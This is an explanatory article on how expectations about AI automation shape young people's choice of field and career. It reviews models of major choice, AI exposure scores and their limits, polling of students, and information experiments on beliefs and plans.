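# How expectations of AI automation are changing young people's education and career choices

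## How people choose a field of study, and what AI exposure measures

Young people decide what to study partly by guessing which jobs will exist several years later and what those jobs will pay. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also considered whether artificial intelligence (AI) will soon do part of the work a course prepares them for, and whether employers will then hire fewer beginners. Many students expect this, and some say they have changed their plans. Economists and pollsters have tried to find out how common this reaction is, whether it appears in enrollment as well as in surveys, and whether the expectations behind it are sound. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, with important studies from Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway.

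### Choosing a field as an investment

Economists treat the choice of a field of study (a "major" at US colleges) as an investment under uncertainty. The student pays now, in tuition and years of effort, for a return that comes later and that nobody can know in advance. Patnaik, Wiswall and Zafar (2020), in *College Majors*, review several decades of research on the subject. In an early model from 1988, a student adds up expected earnings over a working life, counting distant years for less, and then adds whatever the student likes or dislikes about the field apart from money. Later models brought in the risk of not finishing, and let students learn about their own ability along the way. A simple version looks like this:

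value of a field = sum over future years of (chance of a job × pay in that job × discount for the wait) + liking − difficulty

Each term is the student's own estimate, which may be wrong. AI mainly affects the estimates of pay and the chance of getting a job. It could also affect how much the student expects to enjoy the field, if they come to think that machines will do the interesting part.

Among Americans working full time in 2016–18, graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics earned on average 25 to 30 percent more than graduates in the humanities, social sciences and education, though part of that gap reflects who chooses which field. Students also expect pay to differ by field. Wiswall and Zafar (2021), in *New Approaches to Understanding Choice of Major*, describe a survey that asked undergraduates at New York University about their own future pay. On average, women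 expected to earn about 43 percent more at age 30 with a science or business degree than with a humanities or arts degree, and men about 52 percent more, though a small minority of students expected to earn less.

Most students' choices depend on more than pay. Wiswall and Zafar estimated a full model from beliefs of this kind and found that differences in taste mattered more than either expected earnings or perceived ability. *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap*, based on a survey of second-year students at Northwestern University, identifies enjoyment of the coursework and parents' approval as the most important factors. In *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, Ersoy and Speer (2022) gave first-year students at Loyola Marymount University, a private university in Los Angeles, facts about many aspects of each group of majors and asked after each set of facts what they planned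 to study. Students who revised their view of their job prospects also revised their plans, while a changed view of pay made no clear difference. The number of required credits, the share of women among the students and the flexibility of the work afterwards also mattered. The facts generally did not sway the students, about a third of the sample, who were already certain of their major.

All three universities are selective, and their students may be freer than most to choose subjects they like. If the pattern holds more widely, though, worry about finding a job should affect students' choices more than worry about pay, and many students will not change fields even if they are very worried about AI.

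The delay between choosing a field and starting work makes the forecast harder. It ranges from about two years, for a short course or a late choice of major, to five for someone who picks a field before starting a four-year degree. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, note that Americans who graduated in 2024 had to choose a major by 2022 or 2023, many before ChatGPT existed. The class of 2025 was the first with a good chance to take AI into account. Someone choosing at the end of 2026 has to predict the job market of 2028 to 2031. Past adjustments have also taken a few years, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026).

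### Why specific skills raise the stakes

A wrong forecast does little harm if the student can use the same skills elsewhere, but more if the skills are specific, meaning that they lose most of their value outside one occupation. In *Labor market returns to college major specificity*, Leighton and Speer (2020) rank nursing and education as the most specific US majors and put philosophy and psychology among the most general. Specific majors usually lead to higher pay. Early in their careers, graduates of the most specific majors earn 5 to 6 percent more than graduates of majors of average specificity, and 15 to 20 percent more than graduates of the most general.

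Training for a specific occupation is risky because people may end up working outside it. Kinsler and Pavan (2015), in *The Specificity of General Human Capital*, found that US science graduates in jobs unrelated to their field earn about 30 percent less than those in related jobs. In Germany, where most school leavers enter an apprenticeship for a particular occupation, Microeconomic Insights' *When Training and Work Don’t Match* puts the share working outside the occupation they trained for at 40 percent. Eckardt, in *When Skills Are Specific*, found that apprentices who finish when unemployment is high are less likely to work in the occupation they trained for, and that this explains a fifth of their wage loss.

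A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the choice can be to a student's estimate of the chance of finding work. Suppose a specific field pays 106 to those who find work in its occupation and 74 to those who do not, while a general field pays 100 either way. On pay alone, the specific field is the better choice only if the chance of finding that work is above about 81 percent. A student who puts the chance at 90 percent expects 102.8 and chooses the specific field. A student persuaded by news about AI that the chance is 75 percent expects 98 from it and chooses the general field. If the true chance is 90 percent, the second student gives up 2.8 in expected pay, a little under 3 percent. If it is 60 percent, the specific field's expected pay is 93.2, so the first student gives up 6.8, which in this example is more than the second student loses through misplaced fear.

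*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, which compares workers in 18 countries, supports the view that vocational training helps people find work when they are young, but that this advantage shrinks with age, possibly because vocationally trained workers adapt less easily when technology changes. A young person who leaves a university course for a trade because of AI may therefore be swapping one technological risk for a later one.

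### From belief to job

A reaction to AI has to pass through several stages before it changes who does what work. A student forms a belief about AI and an occupation. The belief may change an intention, which is what the student says he or she will study or do. The intention may lead to enrollment, enrollment to graduation, and graduation to a job in the field:

belief → intention → enrollment → graduation → job

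Some people leave the path from major to degree to occupation at every step. Among students who entered Loyola Marymount between 2017 and 2019, 78 percent declared a major on arrival, and 19 percent of those had switched by the start of their third year, according to university records that Ersoy and Speer obtained. That is about 15 of every 100 entrants. Roughly 80 percent of the university's first-year students eventually graduate from it. The link between major and occupation is weaker still. In a survey of US graduates of all ages that the Federal Reserve has analyzed, 46 percent of those who majored in mathematics or computing work in mathematical or computing occupations, and only 30 percent of engineering majors are engineers.

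Evidence about one stage therefore does not prove anything about the next. A poll in which students say AI has made them reconsider does not show that they enrolled in something else. Nor does a fall in a field's enrollment show that beliefs have changed, since tuition, admission rules and targeted aid also alter the mix of majors, as Patnaik and colleagues point out. Stated beliefs are still worth collecting. When Wiswall and Zafar followed up with their New York students in their mid to late twenties, what the students had expected in college correlated strongly with what had happened to them.

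### What AI exposure measures

To test whether students are avoiding work that AI can do, researchers need to identify that work. Most start with an AI exposure score for each occupation, which is the share of the occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team from OpenAI, the research organization OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

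One measure of AI exposure uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 sorted these tasks into three classes. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if that saving would need further software built on top of the language model. All other tasks are unexposed. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed plus half the share that are indirectly exposed, with core tasks counting double. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of them direct, four indirect and three unexposed, would score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On this measure, about 19 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed.

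Exposure scores do not predict displacement, the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would help workers or replace them. If software halves the time an accounting firm needs for a tax return, the firm might employ fewer accountants, cut its prices and take on more clients, or move staff to giving advice. The accountants' score is the same in each case, so a student who reads a high score as a forecast of unemployment is adding an assumption that the raters did not make.

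### From occupations to fields of study

Students choose fields, and a field leads to many occupations. Researchers bridge the gap by looking at where earlier graduates of the field went to work and averaging the scores of those jobs:

field exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the field's graduates in the occupation × AI exposure of the occupation)

Suppose 60 percent of a field's graduates work in jobs with a score of 0.8, 20 percent in jobs with a score of 0.5 and 20 percent in jobs with a score of 0.6. The field's exposure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.70.

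A field's measured exposure depends on which years' graduates are counted. If AI has already pushed some graduates out of exposed jobs, recent data will make their field look safer than it was. Eckhardt and Goldschlag therefore use data on Americans aged 22 to 27 from 2009 to 2019, while Goldman Sachs, whose enrollment analysis is based on a similar average of automation-risk scores, uses data from 2022 to 2024. An average also hides the range of jobs a field leads to. A field that sends everyone into one occupation scored 0.70 has the same average as one that sends half its graduates to jobs scored 1.0 and half to jobs scored 0.4, but only the second has a less exposed alternative that its graduates already take. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, therefore examine both the level and the spread of a major's exposure. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education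 to Artificial Intelligence?*, measures what colleges teach instead of graduates' jobs, by comparing course descriptions with the text of AI patents.

The best-known ranking of fields is the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a staff note by Jean Xiao Timmerman. It uses the same averaging method, with survey data on graduates from 2013 to 2021, but takes its occupation scores from Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked online workers how closely AI applications relate to 52 human abilities and then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation. Mathematics and computing are the group of fields most exposed to AI that handles language, followed by economics and business and then the social sciences. Biology and health are the least exposed by a wide margin. Among popular majors, accounting and political science are especially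 exposed, while nursing is among the least exposed.

Some of the other rankings call for caution because they place fields high that few people would expect AI to make worthless soon. Mathematics teaching is in the top ten for exposure to language AI, and civil engineering ranks above computer science for exposure to AI that generates images. The Federal Reserve figures also measure each field's exposure only relative to the average field, so they don't show whether any field's exposure is high in absolute terms.

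### How far to trust the scores

The overall level of an exposure score is its least reliable part. Giving tasks that need added software a weight of one half was a judgment, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) shows how much the results depend on it. With the 2023 ratings and a weight of one half, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The figure is 5.5 million with a weight of zero and 74.1 million with a weight of one. No data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give now to software that does not yet exist. The three researchers also made new ratings, using more recent models and more information about each job. Scores for individual occupations changed substantially, with paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21.

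The 2023 scores are also out of date. Researchers still use them, although AI systems can now do far more than GPT-4 could. Having a newer model rate the tasks does not simply update the scores, because the results depend on the model. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, cite a study that gave the original instructions to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues add that the task list is American, so anyone who applies the scores in Britain or Denmark must assume that jobs there consist of much the same tasks. They also say that a list of tasks leaves out the judgment and trust needed to do the job as a whole.

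Measures of AI exposure agree more on how occupations rank than on how exposed they are. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between scores that a language model produced and those of Felten and co-authors, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This gives some support to studies that only sort fields into more and less exposed groups. But much of the agreement may come from separating desk work from physical work, which is easy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares the scores of Eloundou and co-authors with a newer measure of the tasks that AI could learn through trial and reward. The two correlate at about 0.92 across all tasks, but only around 0.4 once both exclude tasks that AI cannot do for physical reasons. Exposure scores can therefore separate nursing from accounting with some confidence, but they are much less useful to a student choosing between accounting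 and political science.

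## Measuring what young people believe about AI and their future work

Students act on an impression of what AI will do to the jobs they hope to get, and few will ever look up an exposure score. American pollsters have tried to measure that impression. Their polls put different questions to different people, so the results can all be true even though they look contradictory. In one poll, 73 percent of young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In another, 16 percent of students say they have already changed their field of study because of AI. In a third, 84 percent of respondents say AI is changing jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them.

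### The main polls

The 16 percent figure comes from an annual survey by Lumina Foundation, which promotes education after high school, and the polling company Gallup. In October 2025 they questioned 3,801 Americans aged 18 to 59 who were studying for an associate degree (normally two years) or a bachelor's degree (four years). The survey asked how much, if at all, the students had thought about changing their major or field of study because of the impact AI might have (Zhang and Johnson, *AI has students rethinking their majors*). Fourteen percent answered "a great deal" and 33 percent "a fair amount", according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16 percent said they had already changed.

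Men were more likely than women to have given at least a fair amount of thought to changing majors because of AI (60 percent against 38 percent), and more of them said they had changed (21 percent against 12 percent). Among associate degree students, 56 percent had thought about it and 19 percent had changed, compared with 42 and 13 percent of bachelor's students. Students in vocational programs (71 percent) and technology (70 percent) were the most likely to be reconsidering. The share was 54 percent in both business and the humanities, and 52 percent in engineering. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* gives 34 percent for both health care and the natural sciences.

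This order only partly follows measured exposure to AI. Technology students have more reason to worry than nursing students, but the position of vocational students is harder to explain, since many young people regard hands-on trades as safe from AI. The makeup of the vocational group may explain some of it. The full survey for Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) included 2,209 people working toward a certificate or an industry certification, which is how many Americans train for a trade, but its AI figures cover only students on degree courses.

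Lumina and Gallup also asked students why they had enrolled. Twelve percent named concern about AI's effect on the job market as an important reason, and slightly more named preparing for AI and other new technology. Students cited traditional reasons, such as gaining skills and earning higher pay, far more often. Only people already in college answered, so these figures don't measure how many others decided not to enroll because of AI.

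The television network CNBC and the survey company SurveyMonkey ask workers and students similar questions every quarter. In August 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 39 percent of those in school had considered changing their field of study or coursework, about the same as the four in ten it reported in May. More, 45 percent, had changed or reconsidered which skills to develop. A question about changing fields misses students who respond to AI by learning different things within the same major.

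The August poll also found that 20 percent of workers of all ages were considering a move to a trade or manual job because of AI, but only 3 percent were in the process of switching. Another 4 percent were actively considering or planning it, and the remaining 13 percent thought about it sometimes. Among students, 33 percent thought AI had made college less worthwhile and 30 percent thought it had made college more worthwhile.

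Harvard's Institute of Politics polls Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year, whether or not they are students. GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* reports that in the fall 2025 poll of 2,040 people, 59 percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48 percent for outsourcing and 31 percent for immigration. The 59 percent includes 26 percent who called AI a major threat and 33 percent who called it a minor one. Another 23 percent saw no threat.

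Those answers came from a generation that was pessimistic about most things. Only 13 percent of the same respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, according to Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025). The fall 2026 edition, which surveyed 2,024 people between September 30 and October 7, found record-low optimism about the country's future, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that the share choosing "right direction" fell to 9 percent and that slightly more respondents expected to be worse off than their parents than expected to be better off. People who expect little good of the future in general will probably expect little good of AI too. Because general pessimism should raise all three figures,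 the comparison with outsourcing and immigration is more informative than the 59 percent alone.

The best source for a trend is the Pew Research Center, which asked US adults in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. This was the largest increase in any age group, and it brought young adults level with people aged 30 to 64, who had been more pessimistic in 2024. British polling also shows students changing their plans, including some of the 710 respondents described in Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026).

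### Why the polls give such different pictures

The results vary partly because some questions are closer to the respondent's own life than others. Pew asked about the whole country up to 2046, Harvard about the respondent's own prospects, and Gallup about what students had thought or done. Young people are more hopeful about themselves than about the country. In JUST Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?*, 42 percent of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm to them personally, while 32 percent expected that for the country. A student can therefore believe that AI will destroy many American jobs and still see no reason to change majors.

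Headlines also tend to combine strong and weak answers into one figure. The "nearly half" of students who have thought about changing field include both the 14 percent who gave it a great deal of thought and those who gave it "a fair amount." Harvard's 59 percent drops to 26 percent without those who saw only a minor threat. The weaker answers are real, but they require little commitment, and a student who ticks "a fair amount" may have only talked about it with a roommate.

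The most reassuring result comes from Dartmouth, a selective college in New Hampshire, where 84 percent of respondents see AI as changing the nature of jobs in their desired field as opposed to eliminating jobs (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*). In its own summary, Dartmouth (2026) describes this figure slightly differently, writing that the 84 percent say AI is changing jobs in their field "but not necessarily eliminating them" and that the students "don't believe in a jobpocalypse".

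A student who expects AI to eliminate a third of the entry-level jobs in consulting and transform the rest could readily accept Dartmouth's version. Asked to choose between "changing" and "eliminating", the same student might still pick "changing", because it describes most of the jobs. The 84 percent therefore includes an unknown number of people who expect a harder job search. The answer is also compatible with Gallup's, since someone who thinks AI will transform accounting has a reason to reconsider an accounting major even if the number of accountants stays the same.

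The sample also differs from students nationally. About a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates, 1,201 people, took part, each for a $20 gift card. Women made up 56 percent of the sample and 50 percent of the student body, while international students made up 26 percent of the sample and 13 percent of the student body. Dartmouth did not weight the answers to correct for these differences. The researchers put many of the same questions to a national sample of 1,003 students, which partly shows how Dartmouth students differ from others. Seventy-four percent of the Dartmouth students said strong AI skills would be important for their careers, compared with 55 percent of students nationally. In both groups, 70 percent said AI had made take-home work unfair. Dartmouth students thus look least typical in their opinions about careers, which include the one behind the 84 percent figure.

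But attending a selective college does not by itself make students calm about AI. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates and found that half were concerned that AI would hurt their job prospects. This was two years before the Dartmouth survey, when AI systems were much weaker. If half the students at a similar college were already worried in 2024, the wording of the Dartmouth question probably explains much of the 84 percent.

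Economists often prefer to ask for a probability, because words like "threat" and "concerned" mean different things to different people. Two students who both see a minor threat may have in mind a 2 percent and a 30 percent chance of not finding work. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers for the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent. Unlike an answer such as "a fair amount", a probability can be used to calculate what a field is worth and can later be checked against what happened. However, this figure describes people who already have jobs, while a student's main risk is never getting a first job.

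### How to read "16 percent changed field because of AI"

Of these results, the 16 percent figure comes closest to describing behavior, though it is still self-reported. Students know whether they made a change, but they may be less reliable about whether AI was the reason, and the figure depends on both.

American college students often changed majors even before ChatGPT. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the US Department of Education, followed students who started college in 2011–12 and found that about 30 percent of those with a declared major changed it at least once within three years. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, said in a Fortune interview (2026) that students change majors "all the time", usually for many different reasons.

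The 16 percent looks high against that ordinary rate. Many current students are in their first or second year and have not had three years to change, so the share who have ever changed should be below 30 percent, at a rough guess 20 to 25. Taken literally, Gallup's figure would mean either that AI was behind most of the changes current students have made or that changing has become much more common. Both are possible, but neither fits well with Gallup's conclusion that AI is not yet the main driver of students' academic decisions. It seems more likely that many students had several reasons and agreed that AI was one of them when the survey offered it.

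Judging the effect of AI requires knowing what these students would have done otherwise. Suppose 24 out of 100 students have changed majors, and 16 of those 24 mention AI. If 10 of the 16 would have left anyway because they were failing a required course or had lost interest, then AI caused only six of the changes, although it may also have influenced which majors the other ten chose. A single poll cannot separate these groups. A pollster could get closer by asking everyone whether they had changed majors, then asking for reasons without suggesting any, and comparing the share who had changed with the rate before 2022.

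The figure also doesn't show which way students moved. The Economic Innovation Group points out that Gallup asked whether AI had shaped students' choices, but not how. Some may be leaving fields exposed to AI while others enter them to learn to work with it. In *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026), Brown describes some students entering technology for the opportunity and others leaving it for fear of disruption.

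The same article reports that 26 percent of the switchers moved to the social sciences, 17 percent to business and 13 percent to technology. Together, that is 56 percent of switchers moving to roughly the three groups of fields that the Federal Reserve note ranks as most exposed to language AI, which would be surprising if students were simply avoiding exposure. But these are also large fields that attract many switchers in any year, and a student who left computer science for sociology has still moved to a somewhat less exposed field. Without knowing which fields the students left, we can conclude little about whether they were avoiding exposure.

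The breakdown by field is also easy to misread, because Gallup sorted students by the field they were in at the time of the survey. A student who gave up computer science for nursing counts as a health care student. Twenty-five percent of technology students and 26 percent of vocational students said they had changed what they study because of AI, but many of them may have moved into technology or a trade rather than out of it. The 70 percent of technology students who were thinking about a change, however, were considering leaving their current program. In a passage quoted by Poets&Quants for Undergrads, Lumina and Gallup conclude that AI may be affecting technology and vocational programs both positively and negatively.

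The gap between men and women also suggests that fear is only one reason young people change field in response to AI. Men were nearly twice as likely as women to say they had changed field because of AI, yet JUST Capital found that young men were less worried. In its poll, 56 percent of young men were not concerned about AI cutting entry-level jobs in their field, compared with 45 percent of young women. Men may be responding more to opportunity, or more of them may be in technology courses, where AI gets more attention. The two polls used different samples, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

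Then there is the question of who answered. Lumina and Gallup found their students through an opt-in panel, which means that people had signed up to take surveys and the pollsters did not draw them at random. With a random sample of 3,801, the sampling error on 16 percent would be only about 1.2 points:

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 3,801) ≈ 0.012

The margin-of-error formula does not apply to volunteers, and Lumina Foundation and Gallup give no margin of error for the students, although they give one for a separate survey of graduates. They weighted the students' answers to match all US adults aged 18 to 59 who have a high school diploma and no degree. Most of those adults are not in college, so the weighted sample may not represent US college students.

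Careless answers are another problem with online panels, and they distort small percentages most. If 5 in every 100 respondents click "yes" without reading, a true rate of just under 12 percent would appear as 16 percent. The same carelessness would hardly change a result near 50 percent.

Polls by companies with something to sell deserve more skepticism. One by Superhuman, which Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* describes as a recruitment platform, found that 69 percent of US college students feared AI would make it harder to find a job and that 22 percent had changed their major or concentration because of worries about the job market. A business that serves job seekers benefits from headlines about how hard it is to find a job, and it can choose which results to publicize. The wording matters even more here. The worries behind the 22 percent may have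 had nothing to do with AI, and a change of concentration can be a small adjustment within the same major, so the figure does not confirm Gallup's 16 percent.

Later accounts of a survey can also introduce errors, so a figure that matters to an argument is worth checking against the pollster's own report. Shibu writes that the 16 percent changed because they think AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs, but Gallup's account does not give that motive. She also says 42 percent of all students are reconsidering, though that figure covers only bachelor's students. And she lists the humanities among the least affected fields, although 54 percent of humanities students were reconsidering, the same share as in business.

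### Where the beliefs come from

Students' expectations about AI could come from several sources. There is evidence that some of these sources reach students, but evidence that they change students' minds is harder to find.

Shibu recounts that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear by 2030 and that unemployment might reach 20 percent. Articles for students repeat similar predictions. Pew's figures for pessimism among under-30s rose over the same period, but AI systems also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and young people could see that for themselves. The forecasts, the improvement in AI, or both could explain the rise in pessimism. To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers have to show it to some people and withhold it from others, as the information experiments in the next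 section do.

Friends and older students who are already looking for work are a second source, and here the polls offer something more direct. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. That sounds like mass displacement, but word of a single layoff reaches many people. Suppose 1.5 percent of young people had lost a job this way, and each person knew 20 others well enough to hear about it. The chance that at least one person in such a circle of 21 had lost a job would be

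1 − 0.985²¹ ≈ 0.27

or 27 percent, if the losses were spread at random. A rare event can thus seem common to the people hearing about it. The respondents are also guessing at the employer's motive, which a laid-off worker may not know and a friend is even less likely to know.

Students hear something different in job interviews. Christina Eid, a student at American University in Washington, runs an annual survey of students at its business school. Axios reports that 12 percent said in 2024 that potential employers had asked about their ability to use AI, and 30 percent said so in 2025. The survey is good evidence of what these students heard from employers, but it covers only one school. Such questions give students a reason to learn to use AI, but not necessarily to change fields.

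The influence of parents is mostly an assumption. Their approval ranked among the most important factors in the Northwestern survey of how students choose majors, and parents share the worry about AI. In June 2026, 74 percent of adults aged 30 to 49 and 72 percent of those aged 50 to 64 told Pew Research Center that they expected AI to mean fewer jobs. Some of this worry probably reaches their children, but these figures do not show how often parents advise a child to avoid a field because of AI, or whether the child listens.

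Schools and college advisers may have less influence on what young people believe about AI than one would expect. In the national sample of the Dartmouth survey, 79 percent of students said they had mostly developed their AI skills on their own. JUST Capital found that 49 percent of students and recent graduates thought school had not prepared them to use AI, including 18 percent whose school had never addressed it. Schools that teach little about using AI may also offer little guidance on what it means for careers, although neither survey tested that.

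Direct experience of AI could push beliefs either way. A student who watches a chatbot write a competent essay may conclude that the job of a junior copywriter is doomed. Another, who has had to correct its mistakes, may feel safer. In the August poll by SurveyMonkey, workers' views on how AI would affect the job market varied with how often they used it:

| Use of AI at work | More optimistic | More pessimistic |
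|---|---|---|
| Daily | 35% | 33% |
| Weekly | 16% | 35% |
| Once a month or less | 7% | 52% |
| Never | 5% | 31% |

Pessimism is highest among people who have tried AI but seldom use it. They may have seen enough to worry without gaining any advantage from it. It could equally be that people who dislike what AI may do to jobs use it less for that reason. Occupation may also play a part, since daily users probably do different work from people who never use AI. Hartley and colleagues found no such pattern when they asked workers to estimate the probability of losing their own job to AI. Workers put it at 20 percent whether or not they used AI at work. Using AI may affect how people feel about the job market more than how they judge their own risk. Both results come from workers and may not hold for students.

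Chatbots might also influence students by giving advice. *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reports that 57 percent use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, and in the Dartmouth survey's national sample 61 percent use it to explain difficult concepts. Students who use AI this way could easily ask it what to major in, and Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) treats career navigation as one of the areas where learners now encounter AI. However, figures on coursework do not show how many students ask for such advice or follow it. Even sensible advice could have a large effect, because a popular chatbot may give millions of students much the same view of which jobs are safe, while a parent or adviser speaks to only a few. Any error in that view would steer many students in the same direction at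 once.

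## Testing whether information about AI changes beliefs and plans

Polls can show that students who worry about AI are also more likely to reconsider their field, but the worry may not be the reason. Someone who already finds accounting dull may be quick to believe that AI will ruin it. To learn whether a belief changes a plan, researchers use information experiments, in which randomly chosen participants read a fact or argument that the others do not see.

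### How an information experiment works

Researchers first ask for each participant's prior belief, preferably as a number, such as the chance of finding a job in their field after graduation. They then randomly assign participants to read either the information being tested or something else, ideally a text of similar length on another subject. All participants answer the belief question again, which gives their posterior belief, and say what they intend to study or do. In the most ambitious experiments, researchers later check enrollment or employment records to see what participants did.

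Because participants are randomly assigned what to read, the groups should be similar on average in tastes, grades and what they have already heard about AI. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the text. Even though every participant answers before and after reading, the comparison group is necessary because people often change their answers slightly when asked the same question twice.

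Economists summarize how far people move with a learning rate:

learning rate = (prior − posterior) ÷ (prior − signal)

The signal is the figure the researchers provide. Suppose a student estimates a 70 percent chance of finding a job in the field, reads that the chance is 40 percent, and revises the estimate to 58 percent. The student has moved 12 of the 30 points toward the signal, so the learning rate is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. A rate of 0 means the student ignored the information, and a rate of 1 means the student adopted it completely.

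The rate can be meaningless for a single person. A student who starts at 42 percent, reads 40 and answers 45 has a rate of −1.5, although the three numbers are nearly the same. Researchers therefore estimate an average over many people and subtract the change that occurs without the information. If students in the comparison group who start at 70 percent move to 67 without seeing the information, only 9 of the 12 points are due to the information, and the rate drops to 0.3.

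The same data can link beliefs to plans. Suppose that, relative to the comparison group, the information lowers students' average estimate of the chance of a job by 12 points and the share who intend to enter the field by 3 points. Each one-point drop in the estimate then appears to lower the share by a quarter of a point. This calculation is valid only if the information affects plans through that estimate alone. An article about AI may also make the work sound duller or more exciting, in which case the 3-point drop partly reflects the change in the work's appeal.

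### An early test on students

A few months after ChatGPT's release, Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, surveyed 716 US students recruited through an online platform. The survey took a median of about four minutes. The students first learned that the median starting salary for college graduates was $59,600. They then estimated the chance that their own starting salary would be higher, the chance that a median student in their major would start above that figure, and the salary they expected for themselves. Next, 356 students read an optimistic text about ChatGPT and 360 read a pessimistic one, both adapted from a magazine article. The optimistic text described AI making workers more capable and helping the least skilled most, while the pessimistic one described it destroying well-paid jobs that had seemed safe. All the students then answered the three questions again.

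On average, the students' estimate of their own chance of earning a salary in the top half fell to 90 percent of its earlier level after the pessimistic text and to 96 percent after the optimistic one. Their estimate for the median student in their major fell only after the pessimistic text. Their expected salary did not change in either group.

Expecting the same salary but a smaller chance of exceeding a fixed amount looks inconsistent. Huseynov suggests that students could not translate news about AI into dollars. They may also have become less certain. A student who expects $65,000, give or take $10,000 (one standard deviation of a bell curve), has about a 71 percent chance of earning more than $59,600. If the margin doubles to $20,000 and the expected salary stays the same, the chance falls to about 61 percent. Or students may have remembered the salary they entered a few minutes earlier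 and repeated it.

The experiment establishes a difference between the effects of the two texts, equal to about 6 percent of the student's initial estimate. It cannot show that the optimistic text lowered confidence, because no group read something neutral and answering twice might have had the same effect. The optimistic text was also not entirely optimistic. Both versions opened with a passage about AI automating work that people had thought required human creativity, and both included a question about whether ChatGPT would make inequality worse.

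Huseynov also compared the students with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. The students had read that the magazine had a "factual grade" of 76 percent, and the calculation treats this as the chance that its message is right. An ideal reasoner who starts at 70 percent would fall to 42 percent after bad news and rise to 88 percent after good news. Huseynov estimates that a student who starts at 70 percent would fall to about 48 percent or rise to about 75 percent. The student would therefore respond too little to both kinds of news, but far more to bad news than to good. This imbalance was clear among students outside science and technology but not statistically detectable among students in those fields.

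These estimates are weaker than they look. They leave out every student who moved in the "wrong" direction, which shrinks the sample from 716 to 476 and removes anyone whose confidence fell after the optimistic text. This exclusion helps explain why the estimates imply a much larger fall than the 10 percent found in the full pessimistic group. A grade for how well a magazine sources its articles also does not measure the probability that one of its forecasts will come true for a particular student. Huseynov did not ask whether the students intended to change majors, so the experiment cannot show whether changes in belief affected their plans or later jobs.

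### Experiments with workers

Larger studies of workers also cover plans. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release. They asked respondents what share of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could take over. They then showed a random group the official figure from a German Federal Employment Agency tool, which counts only core tasks that a computer or computer-controlled machine could perform entirely on its own. This measure is stricter than AI exposure, which also counts tasks that AI would only speed up.

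Two-thirds of the workers (67.5 percent) had guessed too low, and only 11 percent came within five points of the official figure. Workers in highly automatable occupations gave much the same guesses as everyone else, so they were the most mistaken. They were also the ones whose plans changed:

| | Less than half of core tasks automatable | Half or more automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess | 20% | 30% |
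| Median official figure | 25% | 75% |
| Effect on stated chance of further training | −0.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Effect on stated chance of retraining for another occupation | +1.5 points | +5.2 points |

The training questions covered the next two years, and further training meant courses of at least 120 hours. In the highly automatable occupations, workers who had not seen the official figure put their chance of further training at 38 percent and of retraining at 26 percent, so an extra 5 points is a noticeable change. But workers who had seen the figure were no more likely to request information about training programs or how to pay for them, even though a request takes far less effort than a 120-hour course. They may have already known where to look, or their stated plans may not have been very firm.

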